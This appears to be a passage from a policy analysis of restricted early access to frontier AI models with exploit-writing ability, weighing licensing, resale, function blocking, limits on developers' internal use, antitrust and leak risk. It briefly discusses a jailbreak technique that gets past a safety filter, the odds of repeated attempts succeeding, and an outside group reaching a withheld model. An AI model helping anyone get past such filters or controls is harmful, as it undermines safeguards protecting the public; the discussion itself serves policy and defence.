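Making it easier to switch suppliers reduces the advantage that comes from customers' habits. Fideres argues that leads in model quality are short-lived and that customers are locked in mainly by the tools that accumulate around a model. A contract could therefore let partners take their instructions, test results and connecting software to another supplier, and bar minimum terms that extend beyond the end of the limits. Letting partners move these materials adds little safety risk, provided they protect any files that describe unpatched flaws.

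### Compulsory licences and resale

Compulsory licensing is poorly suited to limits that last only weeks. Under the 1954 nuclear law, the Atomic Energy Commission had 60 days to hold a hearing on a licence request. Under the same deadline, a firm that applied for Mythos on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing could have waited for a hearing until three days before general release.

A rival AI laboratory would want the model's parameters or training methods, and sharing those is the riskiest remedy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists the release of catastrophically dangerous models among the events that could leave governments unable to restrain AI later. A licence to one laboratory is not a public release, but it creates another place from which the parameters or methods could be stolen.

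Requiring the developer to allow resale is more practical. The developer would host the model, and independent security firms could build it into products for customers outside the programme. This would have helped competitors of Claude Security, which got Mythos 5 before outside vendors' products did. But resale can strengthen the largest cloud companies if they are the resellers, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft were for other Mythos participants. Resellers also make it harder for the developer to see who is using the model, and sophisticated attackers may buy access through intermediaries.

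### Blocking functions instead of whole models

Selling a model with only its dangerous functions blocked reduces the general commercial lead more than any other design, because customers outside the programme can use the model for ordinary work at once. The wait for such work fell from nine weeks with Mythos Preview to none with Fable 5.2. Maldonado argues that officials could have done the same with Fable 5, blocking exploit-writing while Anthropic had a set period to fix the jailbreak.

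Filters are imperfect, however. Anthropic's new filter blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon found. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts aren't independent, and the developer can close suspicious accounts, so the true risk is probably lower, but it is still higher than if the attacker had no access to the model.

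Filters also block defenders, as Hugging Face found when it was under attack. For such emergencies, Commey suggests giving access to responders with verified credentials, or having organisations keep a vetted model on their own machines.

Blocking some functions can give vetted security firms a smaller but permanent lead, because they get each new model without the blocks. A developer may also block functions for commercial reasons. Anthropic's limits on distillation, for example, protected its own lead as well as public safety. An outside body should therefore review the list of blocked functions, and Maldonado's proposed substitute test would suit that review.

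### The developer's own use

None of the previous designs limits how much the developer can use the withheld model to build its successor. In the earlier example, three months at twice the normal pace put a developer three months ahead. If a limit on internal use halved the extra speed, the lead would be 1.5 months. The US government's secret framework reportedly limits employees' access while officials review a model, but outsiders can't check how strictly.

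A limit on internal use could badly hurt safety, because the developer's staff need the model to find its flaws and build safeguards. A narrower rule could cap the computing power that a withheld model uses for capabilities research and exempt safety work. But capabilities and safety work are hard to tell apart, since better coding tools help both. Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how it splits its computing power.

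A rule that binds only one laboratory would give the advantage to its rivals, so the limits would have to apply to all competing laboratories. Competition law makes a voluntary agreement risky. *Pacing Frontier AI Models* (Huijts, 2026) concludes that EU law may allow carefully structured talks on common safety standards, provided they don't obstruct new competitors. The EU's AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models, so it offers little help here. In December 2024, US regulators withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they had not replaced them when *The “Safety” Cartel* appeared in 2026. *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026) reports that a senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

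Law360 reported that the Trump administration dismissed the companies' exemption request as "moat-digging". That objection has some merit, because leading laboratories would gain if a joint slowdown also stopped smaller ones from catching up. A law that applied only above a high level of capability, with outside inspectors, would be less open to the objection than a private agreement.

### Wider access and the risk of leaks

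The main trade-off is that giving more firms access spreads the advantage more widely but creates more places where a model can leak. The table shows the chance of at least one leak in two months if each organisation with access has a small, independent chance each month of letting an outsider in. The monthly risks are invented.

| Organisations with access | 0.1% monthly risk each | 0.5% monthly risk each |
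|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% | 11% |
| 50 | 10% | 39% |
| 200 | 33% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 86% | Almost 100% |

Better security lets a developer admit more organisations at the same total risk. If each one poses a fifth of the risk, the developer can admit five times as many. This is a good reason to require background checks and similar measures, but these requirements keep out the hospitals and small utilities that most need help. Products built on the model may serve them better than direct access.

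The known leak of Mythos Preview had little to do with the number of partners. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group that gained access worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. It reportedly hadn't used the model for attacks. The group could have got in the same way if Anthropic had admitted only one partner, so laboratories need to secure their own suppliers before they blame wider access.

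The number of rivals admitted in each market also matters more than the total number of firms admitted. If partners in the same market split a lead equally, adding a second firm halves each firm's share, while adding an eleventh cuts it only from 10% to 9.1%, but each extra firm adds roughly the same leak risk. A developer that can admit only 50 organisations should therefore choose two or three rivals in each of many markets before it adds a tenth security company. Firms left out would still be behind, as later generic makers were, so they need a quick general release as well.

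### Whether the advantage is an acceptable price

The Stimson Center essay nearly rejects access limits altogether. It argues that they gain only a little time, because open models will soon catch up, and that they divert money and attention from repairing weak systems. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the government cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. Mowshowitz quotes a member of the Abundance Institute who argues that advance approval would slow deployment and concentrate power in regulators.

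These objections fit the Fable 5 order better than Glasswing. The order withheld an ability that other models already had, whereas no public model matched Mythos at writing exploits in April. Access limits and security repairs also don't have to compete for money. Anthropic paid for some open-source security work while it restricted Mythos, and the essay offers no evidence that access limits caused the proposed budget cut.

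Some supporters of limits acknowledge that the limits favour insiders. Mowshowitz thinks that advance review of the most capable models may already be necessary, but he sees serious drawbacks and expects well-connected companies to exploit a system without clear rules. To address this, he proposes a formal process confined to the largest models. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, by a safety advocate, would make staged release a regular policy, partly because each round creates a public record that later rules can draw on.

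Ee and Kraprayoon also concede that managed access delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to check, and divides firms into those with access and those without. They think a head start justifies these drawbacks only if defenders use it, and they compare a wasted head start to China's Covid-19 lockdowns, which gained time but did not protect enough of the elderly.

Mosk's results give this view some support. After Glasswing began, a newly disclosed flaw in a partner's product became less likely to be one that attackers were already exploiting. The drop was about 70% when Mosk used the Chinese firms as the comparison, and about 60% with the large firms from other countries. Such flaws are especially dangerous because no patch exists yet, and half of them stay unpatched for at least nine days after someone detects an attack. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so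 there is no proof yet that the partners' customers suffered fewer attacks.

The lasting advantage is hardest to judge for the cryptography findings that Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back, because repairs are slow, which justifies secrecy but also prolongs the advantage. A 30- or 90-day deadline for disclosure would probably be too short. The companies and the government could still name the officials responsible, set dates for reviewing the secrecy, and warn allied governments and rival software makers early enough for them to start replacing the affected method.
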